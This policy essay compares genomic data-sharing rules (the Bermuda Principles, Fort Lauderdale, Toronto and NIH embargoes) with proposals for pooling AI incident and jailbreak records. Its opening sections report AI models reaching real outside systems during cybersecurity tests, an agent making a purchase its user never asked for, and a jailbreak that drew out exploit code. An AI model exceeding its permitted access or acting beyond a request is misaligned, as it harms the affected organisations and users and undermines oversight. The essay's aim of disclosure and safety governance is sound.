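# Genomic Data-Sharing Agreements as a Model for Pooling AI Incident and Red-Team Data

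## What would be pooled, and why genomics is a useful comparison

Genomic data-sharing agreements set rules for how laboratories, research funders and databases share genetic data with one another and with the public. The best known dates from 1996, when the teams of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, agreed to put their results in public databases, ideally within 24 hours. Later agreements added waiting periods, application forms, user contracts and, in a few cases, redaction. By then it was clear that sharing genetic data could expose private information about the people it came from, deprive a laboratory of credit for its work, or help someone make a dangerous virus.

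AI developers, and the evaluators and governments that test their systems, face a similar problem. They hold records of how AI systems have failed, how people have got past the safeguards and what the systems can do under test. Each organisation sees mainly its own records. A common pool would be more useful than the separate collections, but some of the records would help an attacker, and others could expose the firm that supplied them to legal action. "Safety record" here means anything such a pool might hold.

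### Incidents, jailbreaks and evaluation results

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or exceeds the limits people set for it. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic's Claude models got into the real computer systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests because the test environments were misconfigured. An entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), summarises these breaches. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions a less serious incident, in which an AI agent bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices.

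A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of the company's recent internal evaluations that found further faults in how test environments were set up. Models had used these faults without compromising any outside system. Such a record may be nearly as instructive as an incident to anyone trying to prevent the next breach, and nobody outside the company would otherwise know of it.

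A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model produce what its safeguards would normally refuse. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 and had it identify a number of software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of the Amazon report and on 12 June placed export controls on the model and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the Commerce Secretary confirmed that the controls had been relaxed.

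The same episode also produced an evaluation result, a record of what a system did under test. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models from three developers, several of them older or weaker, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic had an interest in this result, and it published the comparison only after the dispute was over. With access to comparable results in an independent pool, officials could have checked in June whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new. As Anthropic points out, they also had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak.

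### What pooling would add

The Claude incidents are the clearest evidence that one firm's record can help another. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) recounts how they came to light. OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity runs and found the three cases, the oldest from April. This single example cannot show how often pooling would help, but it does show that a failure can go unnoticed in a company's logs until a rival discloses a similar one.

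Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe the general pattern: failures that one organisation discovers often remain unknown to others until they recur. The leaders they interviewed in industry, government and civil society ranked the sharing of information and incidents as the second most important priority in AI security. (Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the testing firm that was Anthropic's partner in the evaluations that went wrong.)

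Pooling would also let developers fix flaws found in another company's product. Some jailbreaks work on many models, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that organisations receiving reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default. Whoever discovers such a flaw has to report it to each developer separately. Of the 12 reporting systems surveyed, eight coordinate with other organisations in some way and only three let the reporter stay anonymous.

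The third gain, being able to compare reports, is the hardest to get. One of the surveyed forms has 53 fields and another has seven. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and the only difference is that safety engineers use the first term and security specialists use the second. If a pool accepted reports as they stand, analysts would struggle to count anything in it.

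Pooling incident and red-team data will not change much where a firm already knows how to fix a problem but has not done so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and calls for stronger incentives to adopt them.

### What holds it back

The obvious worry is that anyone who reads a jailbreak can use it until the developer fixes it, and sometimes afterwards on other models. A less obvious worry is that collections of attacks could be used to train models to give more harmful responses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early account of attacks on language models by people hired or invited to find their weaknesses, notes this risk, but also notes that the same data can help developers build safer systems.

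Liability may be the larger obstacle in practice. In 2018, Sean McGregor began work on what became the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, hoping that companies and governments would collect their own records and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this has not happened as hoped, and blames the law of damages. A candid account of what went wrong and why is useful evidence for a plaintiff's lawyer, and a court can order the company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand more suits waiting on the outcome. McGregor now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, which is sensible for a company but a considerable retreat from the original hope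 of sharing records.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) suspect that fear of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered, because an acknowledged report is proof that the company knew about the jailbreak.

Rivalry also discourages developers from sharing. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes this as a classic collective action problem. All developers might gain if everyone disclosed their failures, but each does better by keeping quiet, because a developer that discloses takes the damage to its reputation alone unless it can trust competitors to do the same.

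Pooling incident reports also raises a privacy problem, because a report may have to include what a user typed, and people tell chatbots a great deal. Bloomberg Government describes a case in which private conversations with language models turned up in search results. A complete public record of that leak would expose the conversations again.

No single remedy deals with all four. Removing the attack text from a report makes it less useful to criminals, but the report is still evidence against the company. Removing the company's name helps with liability and rivalry, but a working jailbreak in the report is just as dangerous.

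### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body through which leading developers run a closed exchange of safety information. It presented these definitions on 14 May 2026 at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency.

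| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
| Main actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

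In the Claude incidents, cutting a faulty test environment off from the internet would be response. Notifying a regulator, where a law requires it, would be reporting. Telling other developers which mistake had left the environment online would be sharing. Of the three, sharing most directly helps a company that has not yet had the problem.

These definitions come from the industry. In a longer brief, the Frontier Model Forum also argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, and that taking part in an exchange should not accidentally trigger a duty to report. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they benefit from a narrow rule. Still, the reasoning is fairly sound, because companies' lawyers will limit contributions to a pool if each one might start a regulatory case. A supporter of a federal incident database quoted by Bloomberg Government makes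 much the same distinction, with mandatory reports for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure and voluntary ones for near misses.

NIST staff used the workshop to classify the incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes one category for attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, and another for harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. A jailbreak can fit both categories, since it is an attack on a model and often a step towards misusing it.

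Genomic data-sharing agreements are a useful model for handling AI incident and red-team records once their holders are willing or obliged to share them. They offer little guidance on how to contain an incident or when the law should require a report.

### The genomics a newcomer needs

*How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?*, from yourgenome, defines a genome as the complete set of genetic instructions for building and maintaining an organism. DNA carries those instructions in four chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A sequence is the order of these letters along a stretch of a genome, so it fits in an ordinary text file that anyone who has it can copy. A variant is a place where one genome differs from another. Most human variants do little or nothing, but some raise the risk of a disease. A variant in a virus may change how well the virus spreads.

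Scientists deposit genetic sequences in databases. GenBank, in the United States, is open to anyone. The Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) links people's genetic variants to information about their health, and investigators must apply for access and give a legitimate scientific reason. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), only federal employees sat on the committee that decided on these applications, which many researchers disliked because it left them no say.

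A person's genome, stored as a text file written in four letters, can reveal their risk of illness and, because every genome is distinctive, sometimes their identity. People may therefore want to restrict access to it. During the Human Genome Project, many people feared that employers and health insurers would use such data against them.

A rival laboratory can also use the file to benefit from months of work it didn't do. David Haussler recalls in the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that, before the Human Genome Project, successful investigators held on to their data for as long as they could.

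Someone who wants a weapon has little interest in human sequences but might value data on what makes a virus more dangerous. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed limits on some infectious-disease data, arguing that nobody can withdraw such data once they are on the open web. The restrictions would cover only a small fraction of biological datasets. Euronews (2026) describes the proposal as having five levels, with everyday biology data at the lowest level, which has no restrictions.

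AI safety records have counterparts to all three dangers. The user whose conversation appears in an incident report is like the research participant, competing developers are like competing laboratories, and someone looking for a working jailbreak is like someone looking for a dangerous virus. The comparison is imperfect. Genomics dealt with these dangers in separate agreements, and the National Academies observe that the main US policies on sharing genomic data addressed human privacy, not biosafety. A company that files an incident report also fears handing over evidence against itself, a risk that a laboratory doesn't usually face when it deposits a sequence. And a person's genome stays sensitive for life, whereas Gekker and colleagues note that a vulnerability in an AI system may become irrelevant within months.

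### Four questions for any sharing agreement

Agreements as different as these are easier to compare if one puts the same questions to each.

1. When do others get the data? There are two clocks here, because an agreement may let outsiders see data at once and still make them wait before they publish on them.
2. Who gets them? The answer may be everyone, approved applicants or a closed group, and it may differ within one record. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would make the research question of a biological safety test public, keep detailed methods among trusted networks and hold a model's specific vulnerabilities private.
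3. What may recipients do with them? The terms of *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of AI models' safety on biomedical questions, tell approved users not to redistribute its restricted material or use it to make models more capable.
4. Who decides, and who enforces the terms? Somebody has to read the applications, notice a breach and be able to do something about it.

*Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) compares open release, controlled access and enclaves, in which researchers analyse data inside a protected system. Each arrangement offers more protection than the one before it, but access costs more to maintain. Controlled access can also cause delays, and the data may become unavailable if the access committee becomes unable or unwilling to do its job.

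### Earlier proposals

People who want to pool AI safety records have looked to many industries for models. McGregor and the Frontier Model Forum point to aviation and nuclear power. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical research and civil aviation, but calls the analogies imperfect. Gekker and colleagues suggest a sharing centre like those that banks, energy companies and hospitals already have, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse for jailbreaks modelled on one that has served cybersecurity since 1988. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* presents a draft for a confidential exchange of AI security incidents and near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the coalition behind it includes more than 120 organisations. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*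 (2025) comes closest to biology, because the sectors it compares with AI include dual-use life-science research, which could serve both medicine and weapons.

None of these is modeled on genomic data-sharing agreements, and no published proposal for AI safety records appears to be. The closest precedent is a Stanford Social Innovation Review essay in which Lilian Coral calls for an international meeting on large language models, like the one in Bermuda that produced the 1996 agreement. But the essay is about releasing the models themselves. Coral presents the Human Genome Project as a lesson in openness and complains that AI policy dwells too much on risk, so the essay offers little help with records that are risky to release.

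Genomics adds to more familiar comparisons, such as aviation, by showing how to decide who gets access to shared data. Aviation is the better guide to getting people to report mistakes without fear of punishment, but an air accident report seldom helps a saboteur much, whereas a jailbreak report may contain the whole attack. Genomics researchers began with an agreement to share all the data openly, and over thirty years they have worked out which data anyone may copy and which should require approval.

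## The Bermuda Principles: releasing human genome data every day

In late February 1996 about fifty people, including laboratory heads, computing specialists and officials from funding bodies, met at a hotel in Bermuda to plan how to sequence the human genome, 99 per cent of which was still unsequenced. The main sponsor was the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reconstructs the meeting from its transcript, handwritten notes and later interviews. Its account is considerably more complicated than the popular story that scientists gave everything away overnight.

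Most biologists at the time released their data when they published an article about them. The Human Genome Project's two American funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, already wanted data released within six months. The Bermuda meeting set a goal of releasing them within a day.

### What the scientists agreed

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence* reproduces the principles as the Human Genome Organisation, an international coordinating body, reported them. They applied to large-scale sequencing centres "funded for the public good":

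- All human sequence from these centres should be freely available and in the public domain.
- Centres should release assemblies as soon as possible. In "some centres", assemblies longer than 1 kb would go out automatically every day.
- Centres should submit finished, annotated sequence to the public databases immediately.

A sequencing machine reads DNA in short pieces, and software joins the overlapping pieces into longer stretches called assemblies. The scientists who proposed the threshold of one kilobase (kb), or 1,000 letters, thought shorter assemblies were unlikely to be accurate. Longer assemblies still had gaps and mistakes, and finishing them was slow because people had to close the gaps, correct the letters and mark the known genes. A second Bermuda meeting, in 1997, set a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters for most finished sequence.

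The principles therefore covered rough drafts as well as results. Anyone could download a draft, study it and build a product on it without applying to a committee or waiting for the laboratory to publish. Some centres would release data daily, but the wording was more cautious than its reputation and did not oblige the others to do the same.

### A habit from worm research

The proposal came from John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, and Robert Waterston, who ran a sequencing centre in St. Louis. Both had spent years studying the roundworm *C. elegans*. By the late 1980s about a hundred laboratories were working on the worm, often on projects too long to yield frequent articles, so they kept one another informed through workshops and a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. Sulston began mapping the worm's genome in 1983. One or two central laboratories could produce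 the map, but they needed the other laboratories to locate the genes on it. He sent out updates as fast as the networks of the day allowed, which sometimes meant using magnetic tape and a delay of a month or more.

Until 1993, Sulston and Waterston held back unfinished sequence because they thought it too unreliable for colleagues to build on. They changed their minds after software for joining the pieces and scoring each letter's reliability improved. In late 1994 they began posting drafts on their own laboratories' sites, since the public databases did not yet accept unfinished data. A month before the Bermuda meeting, St. Louis was updating its files nightly, but the Sanger Centre was updating only weekly.

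One practical use of early release was quality control across the project's many laboratories. Centres could compare their drafts and catch pieces that the software had joined wrongly. In 1997 they agreed to a trial in which they would reassemble one another's raw data and look for discrepancies.

Another was coordination, because two centres that unknowingly sequenced the same region would waste a great deal of money. Each centre therefore announced the regions it intended to sequence in a shared index. But a centre could reserve half a chromosome this way and then do very little, so the 1997 meeting limited each claim to one year and to roughly three times the amount of sequence the centre had released in the year before. Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, described the wider effect as "punishment by public humiliation".

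Another stated aim of the principles, more to do with fairness, was to stop the large centres from gaining a privileged position in the use and control of the sequence. Whoever reads a stretch of DNA first has a head start in finding its genes. In the worm project, the central laboratories deliberately avoided using the data before anyone else could. Daily release removed most of the head start without relying on laboratories to hold back.

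Daily release also made some patents harder to get. In 1991 the NIH had applied for patents on hundreds of human gene fragments, most of whose functions were unknown, and several companies followed. A published sequence counts as "prior art", public knowledge that defeats a claim that an invention is new. Most of the Bermuda delegates wanted to block patents on sequence that nobody understood but did not object to patents on genes with a known use, so later accounts of the principles as a stand against all gene patents are wrong.

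Some scientists objected to releasing data so quickly. Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist, boycotted the meeting and afterwards criticised "real-time release of raw data". He thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, whose Maryland operation took a rival approach to sequencing, argued in *Science* against imposing the rule on every laboratory, because the data would not have been peer reviewed or checked much by the laboratories that produced them. One delegate said many people were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", since everyone would see what had gone wrong in the past two weeks.

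Sulston answered that a draft was a pre-release, which people could use or ignore, and that it didn't affect the quality of the finished product. This is a good answer for DNA sequence, because a better version soon replaces a bad draft and the main harm until then is wasted effort. It answers the complaint about embarrassment less well, and that is the complaint an AI developer would recognise.

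### From a show of hands to a grant condition

The delegates voted on the principles by a show of hands, each in a personal capacity. Official reports described the result as unanimous. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's genome programme, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one place in his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. He later said that most people in the room had no authority to commit their funders, and that he was not sure he had that authority himself. When a third meeting extended the principles to other organisms, the *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence* (1998) said that the attendees supported them "as individual scientists" and that the statement bound no funding agency.

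Funders gave the principles force by writing them into grants. The Wellcome Trust did so in 1996 for its human sequencing. On 9 April of that year, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the NIH institute Collins led, published its terms for the American pilot centres. NHGRI (1996) required each centre to adopt a policy of rapid release to public databases as "a condition of the award".

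The American terms were at first looser than the Bermuda ideal. NHGRI's *Pilot Study Explores Feasibility of Sequencing Human DNA* (1996) announced grants to six centres worth over $18 million in the first year and encouraged the centres to release preliminary data "within a few days or weeks". In April 1997 the institute called on its large-scale grantees to release assemblies of 2 kb or more within a day of generating them, according to the policy history in NHGRI (2003). Mark Guyer, who administered the grants at the time, quotes the 1997 policy's funding condition in *Lessons from Other Genomics Projects* (2012), his slides for a later project in Africa. No award would receive funding until the institute had approved an acceptable release plan, a condition that leaves a funder with much less need to pursue grantees who fail to release their data.

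The threat was credible because there were few alternatives. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing, and the other partners knew that the two could finish the genome without them. Waterston recalled that if a centre's data "wasn't out there, it didn't count" towards the reference sequence. China's entry in 1999 depended on its funders accepting daily release.

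NHGRI could not simply forbid patents through its grant conditions, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allows American universities and small companies to patent inventions they make with federal money. Instead, it discouraged patent applications on raw sequence, promised to monitor its grantees, and warned that it might seek an exception to the Act for future grants if this proved insufficient. It never sought one. The centres seem to have voluntarily refrained from patenting raw sequence, although some patented genes they had studied further.

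Centres followed the timetable less consistently. In 1997 some were still releasing data only every three months, for technical reasons. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was usually an aspiration, and that the important change was releasing data well before publication. They also think this looseness helped the principles survive, because centres and governments could agree to the ideal and adjust their practice later. That seems right, but it worked only because the main funders kept pressing centres to comply.

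### Germany, Japan and France

The pressure was most visible abroad, where daily release conflicted with patent law. American scientists had a year after publishing a discovery to apply for a patent on it. Europeans had no such grace period, so publishing early could prevent them from patenting even a real invention. Daily release therefore burdened American industry much less than its competitors.

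Germany's research ministry had promised industry early access to genome data. Laboratories in its genome programme put their data in a central database, where they could keep them confidential for up to six months. A consortium of pharmaceutical and chemical companies then had three months of privileged access before public release. In March 1997 Collins and Aristides Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's genome work, wrote to the ministry that if this continued, Germany would by definition not be taking part in the Human Genome Project. Patrinos wrote this even though he was himself sceptical of nightly release. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencers, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish data immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had agreed to exempt the sequencing laboratories, but it kept the old arrangement for other laboratories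 until 2004. It later said that it could not trace any patents to the companies' early access.

Japan's funding agency reviewed finished sequence before releasing it, which could take six months. In March 1998 Collins, Patrinos and Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust complained about this in a letter to Ken-ichi Matsubara, who led other parts of the Japanese genome programme. The agency never adopted a formal policy of daily release, but the leading Japanese group followed the principles under what its director called a "non-written agreement". Two other teams completed their grants under the old rules. In France, the national sequencing centre released its own human sequence daily but could not promise the same for joint projects with other laboratories, because the research ministry wanted patents in return for its money.

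All three governments kept their general policies on commercial science, but officials made exceptions or ignored violations because their countries' scientists wanted to stay in the project.

### Celera and the cost of restricted data

In May 1998 Venter announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project. The company planned to sell access to its database, patent selected genes and release data every three months. Within weeks a committee of the US House of Representatives asked whether the public project had become redundant.

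Collins cited the 24-hour rule to defend the project. He told the committee that Celera's promise of quarterly release was not binding and might end if the company's management or shareholders' views changed. Public funding continued, and Celera never released its data quarterly. But Maxson Jones and colleagues argue that the contest also inflated the importance of daily release, which had begun as one workable schedule among several and became a symbol of public science. Open release was also awkward for the public project because Celera was free to use the project's data, and did so in assembling its own genome.

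Celera and the public project both published drafts of the human genome in February 2001. From then until 2003, Celera had sequenced some genes that the public project had not. Anyone could view Celera's data for free, and academics could use them for non-commercial research and publish the results. Nobody could redistribute the data, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the public project would cover the same genes within about two years.

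This gave the economist Heidi Williams an unusual chance to measure how restricted access affects later research. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), she compared 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first with 2,851 others that entered the public domain in 2001. For each gene, she counted later publications and the links researchers had found to traits or diseases, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it.

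| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The raw gap overstates the effect. Early on, the public project had targeted genes that doctors already cared about, so the ones left to Celera were less promising on average. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the difference in publications fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene.

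She therefore ran two further tests. In the first, she followed each gene over time and found that research increased once the gene left Celera's control. A gene had 0.11 fewer publications a year while it was under Celera's terms, compared with an average of 0.24 for all genes. In the second, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. The two groups had similar publication records beforehand, so which genes were restricted for the extra year was close to random. Annual publications soon evened out, but the genes that became public later still had fewer known links to traits or diseases in 2008. The results fit the view that a year of restriction means a year of lost research that is not made up afterwards.

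Williams estimates the overall reduction in research and product development at about 20 to 30 per cent. The estimates for publications alone range from 12 to 45 per cent of the average, depending on the method. Some of the missing work may have moved to other genes, in which case science as a whole lost less than these estimates. She does not claim that the world would have been better off without Celera, whose arrival probably sped up the public project.

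The study provides strong evidence for open access but almost none about daily release. It compares genes under a restrictive contract with genes in the public domain, and the results would presumably have been much the same if the public project had released its data every month. Maxson Jones and colleagues go too far when they cite it as proof that daily sharing was better for innovation.

Celera's restrictions seem to have discouraged even people they did not apply to, which may be the paper's most useful finding for anyone designing a shared repository. Academics were free to use Celera's data, but one scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could show it to her graduate students. Terms of access that are hard to interpret can put off legitimate users.

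### Why it worked for the genome

Six American centres shared the Human Genome Project's pilot grants, and by 1999 only five centres, four of them American, were doing most of the sequencing. Their leaders knew one another and spoke by telephone every week. A small number of funders supported them, specifically to create a public resource, so releasing data was part of the work they were paid to do. A company's record of its own AI failures is a by-product of its work, and one it would often prefer not to have.

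The rule was also easy to apply because a computer could check whether an assembly was longer than a thousand letters and post it without anyone making a decision. No comparable test exists for whether an event counts as a near miss, or whether a jailbreak is serious enough to report.

Most important, the data were not very dangerous. An error in a draft might waste a colleague's time, but anonymous reference sequence gave a malicious reader little that could be used to cause harm. Guyer notes that when researchers began to sequence people whose traits and illnesses they had also recorded, in the mid-2000s, the data went into controlled-access databases. Giving data producers fair credit had become a problem earlier, and funders, scientists and journal editors met in Fort Lauderdale in 2003 to address it. Something like the Bermuda rules might suit incident reports with the private details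 removed, but would not suit working jailbreaks.

Governments, insurers and companies that rent out computing power could make sharing safety records a condition of their contracts with AI developers. But they have less leverage over a leading developer than the NIH and the Wellcome Trust had over the sequencing centres they funded, because the developer has other customers and suppliers.

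## Fort Lauderdale and Toronto: embargoes and credit for those who release early

A laboratory that posted its sequence every night, as the Bermuda Principles encouraged, also gave it to its competitors. Scientists advance their careers mainly by publishing papers, and the laboratory risked being scooped, because anyone could download a genome, analyse it and publish first without having produced any of the data.

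The risk grew when laboratories changed how they sequenced. Bermuda's daily release applied only to assembled sequence. In the late 1990s some projects adopted the whole-genome shotgun method, which breaks a genome into random fragments and usually joins them only late in the project, so the rule would have let them keep their data to themselves for most of that time. In December 2000 NHGRI therefore extended its policy to the sequencing machines' raw output, known as traces, and asked for it weekly. The institute recognised that such early release could let others publish the first paper on a genome before its producers did, so it agreed that others could use the traces for anything except publishing a complete assembly, or another large-scale analysis, before the producers had published theirs.

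Few people paid attention to this condition until early 2002, when scientists began to argue about whether such a limit should apply to whole-genome assemblies in the public databases. In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust brought data producers, users, database staff, journal editors and funders to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to settle the question.

### What each side took on at Fort Lauderdale

The delegates reaffirmed rapid release and recommended it for all types of sequence data. They also wanted it for "community resource projects", which exist specifically to create data or materials for other scientists. A laboratory that sequences a few genes to answer its own question falls outside this definition.

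To keep the system fair, the delegates divided responsibility among funders, producers and users. *Genomic data sharing: you don't know what you've got (till it's gone)*, a 2025 comment in *Nature Reviews Genetics*, includes an abridged list of each group's duties in its supplement.

Funders were to decide which projects counted as community resources and make free release a condition of the grant. They were also to pay for the upkeep of the data and for the producers' own first analyses. Money for analysis gives a centre a better chance of publishing first.

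Producers were to release good data immediately and without restrictions. Where feasible, they would also publish a project description at the outset, a new kind of scientific article that set out what the project would sequence, which analyses the producers planned to do and when they expected to release data. Users could then cite the description before a full paper existed, and they knew which analyses the producers hoped to publish themselves. NHGRI did not regard the description as equivalent to the first peer-reviewed analysis, so a centre that had published a description still had its main paper to write.

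Users were to cite the source and respect the producers' plans but were otherwise free to use the data "in any creative way". They were also to help journals and funders keep the system fair through peer review, for example by objecting to a manuscript that pre-empted an analysis announced in a project description.

Nothing compelled users to behave this way. Producers had to accept that some would break the etiquette, as "a necessary risk set against the considerable benefits of immediate data release". NHGRI thought the risk tolerable because the big sequencing centres faced fairly little direct competition, and because nobody could guarantee them the first paper without restrictions that might put off other users. The policy it proposed after the meeting placed no limits on use. On paper, the dispute over the condition of 2000 ended with more openness, and producers had to rely on etiquette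 to protect them.

This was a reasonable bargain for a large centre with a steady grant and more genomes to sequence, but it offered much less to a small group that had spent years on a single dataset.

### What Toronto added

By 2009 sequencing had become cheap enough for many more laboratories to produce very large datasets, and other fields were struggling with their own sharing policies. That May, Genome Canada and other funders held a workshop in Toronto for scientists, ethicists, lawyers and journal editors. According to NHGRI, the participants endorsed rapid release for several other kinds of biological data, such as chemical structures, and for clinical resources such as tissue banks and studies that follow groups of patients.

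The Toronto statement also gave separate advice to funders, editors, producers, users and peer reviewers. The *usage policy* of MusaBase, a banana genetics database, appears to repeat this advice. The statement advised funders to have the release plan assessed in peer review, agree analysis plans and timelines in advance, and help develop consent, security and access arrangements that protect research participants. The Fort Lauderdale duties dealt with credit and did not cover protecting participants.

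Producers should tell users what data are coming, how good they are, which analyses are planned, and whom to contact. Ideally they would publish this near the start of the project in a citable "marker paper", which is essentially a project description. They could also use a citable web page, which a small laboratory can put up in an afternoon.

Researchers who released data early still relied on courtesy for credit. In *Unpublished genomic data*, Nanda and Kowalczuk (2014) describe the Bermuda, Fort Lauderdale and Toronto rules as "gentlemen's agreements" that depend on goodwill and communication.

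### Knowledge latency and rights latency

In *Data Sharing, Latency Variables and Science Commons* (2010), the legal scholar Jorge Contreras studies how genome policies used delays to settle disputes between data producers and users. He distinguishes knowledge latency, the time between producing data and letting others see them, from rights latency, the time between producing data and letting others use them freely. He recommends that designers of a shared collection first identify the groups with a stake in it and what each one wants, and then adjust the two delays until every group can accept the result.

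For a long time, American funders changed both delays together. *Science article has implications for all rapidly developing fields* (2010), from Washington University in St. Louis, summarises Contreras's history. Government-funded genome researchers once had 12 to 18 months to release their data. The limit later fell to six months and then to 24 hours.

In 2007, the NIH separated access to data from the right to publish on it in a policy for genome-wide association studies, which search the whole genome for variants that are more common in people with a particular trait or disease. NIH (2007) strongly encouraged investigators to submit detailed data as soon as they had checked its quality. Approved researchers could begin analysing the data immediately, but they were not to publish for up to 12 months after the database made the data available. The embargo also covered conference talks,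 abstracts and blogs. The database would prominently display the date the embargo expired and list every user's name and approved project, so the investigators who submitted data could see who was working on it.

The agency had proposed nine months. Scientists replied that the studies were complex and journals slow, and some feared that a deadline would make producers rush out weak papers. The NIH added three months but refused to go further, because it thought a longer period would undermine the benefits of sharing. Pablo Gejman, a psychiatry professor at Northwestern University, called even a year "a tight squeeze" in The Scientist's *NIH genetic database "a good start"* (2007).

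NIH (2014) replaced the embargo with a delay before release. Investigators submit human data once they have cleaned them, typically about three months after generating them. The NIH may then hold partly processed data for six months. Once it releases them, approved users may publish whenever they like.

| Policy | Knowledge latency | Rights latency |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda, 1996 | 24 hours, as an ideal | The same |
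| Fort Lauderdale, 2003, as NHGRI proposed to apply it | 24 hours for most assemblies, a week for traces; whole-genome assemblies once they pass quality checks | The same on paper; by courtesy, large analyses wait for the producers' first paper |
| NIH, 2007 | The time needed for quality control | Quality control plus up to 12 months |
| NIH, 2014, partly processed human data | About nine months | The same |

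For the two NIH policies, "free use" still means use within the terms of an access agreement.

Suppose that checking and cleaning a dataset takes three months under either NIH policy. Under the 2007 rules, a scientist can see the data after three months but has to wait up to 15 months to publish. Under the 2014 rules, the scientist can do both after nine months. The 2007 embargo is better for someone who needs an early warning or wants to check a result, while the 2014 delay is better for someone whose work is worth little until it is published.

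### How the embargoes held up

The best-known breach came soon after the 2007 policy took effect. At the end of August 2009, the journal *PNAS* published a paper online that used NIH data under embargo until late September. One of the four authors had signed the agreement not to publish, apparently without some of the others knowing. The journal required the authors to retract the paper, although nobody had questioned the science.

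NeuroDojo's blog post *Retracting a paper when the science is sound* (October 2009) objected to the penalty. Journals normally retract papers because the findings are unreliable, but this retraction punished three people who had not signed anything. The post argued that the NIH should have enforced its own agreement. The journal had few other options, because editors have little between expressing disapproval and retracting a paper. A reader jokingly suggested retracting the paper and reinstating it a month later, which made some sense because the embargo had already expired by then.

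The NIH did have penalties of its own. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists 38 violations of all kinds between 2007 and July 2018, a period in which the agency approved 42,292 requests for data. Five of the 38 concerned embargoes:

- Two users published papers too early. One entry fits the *PNAS* case, though the list names nobody.
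- One user presented findings at a conference before the embargo ended.
- A trainee submitted a conference abstract too early. The mistake came to light when the trainee asked the NIH how to acknowledge the data, and the NIH had the abstract withdrawn.
- An investigator who was submitting data left the embargo at the system's default of zero months instead of 12. Another scientist then submitted a paper in good faith, and the investigator let it go ahead.

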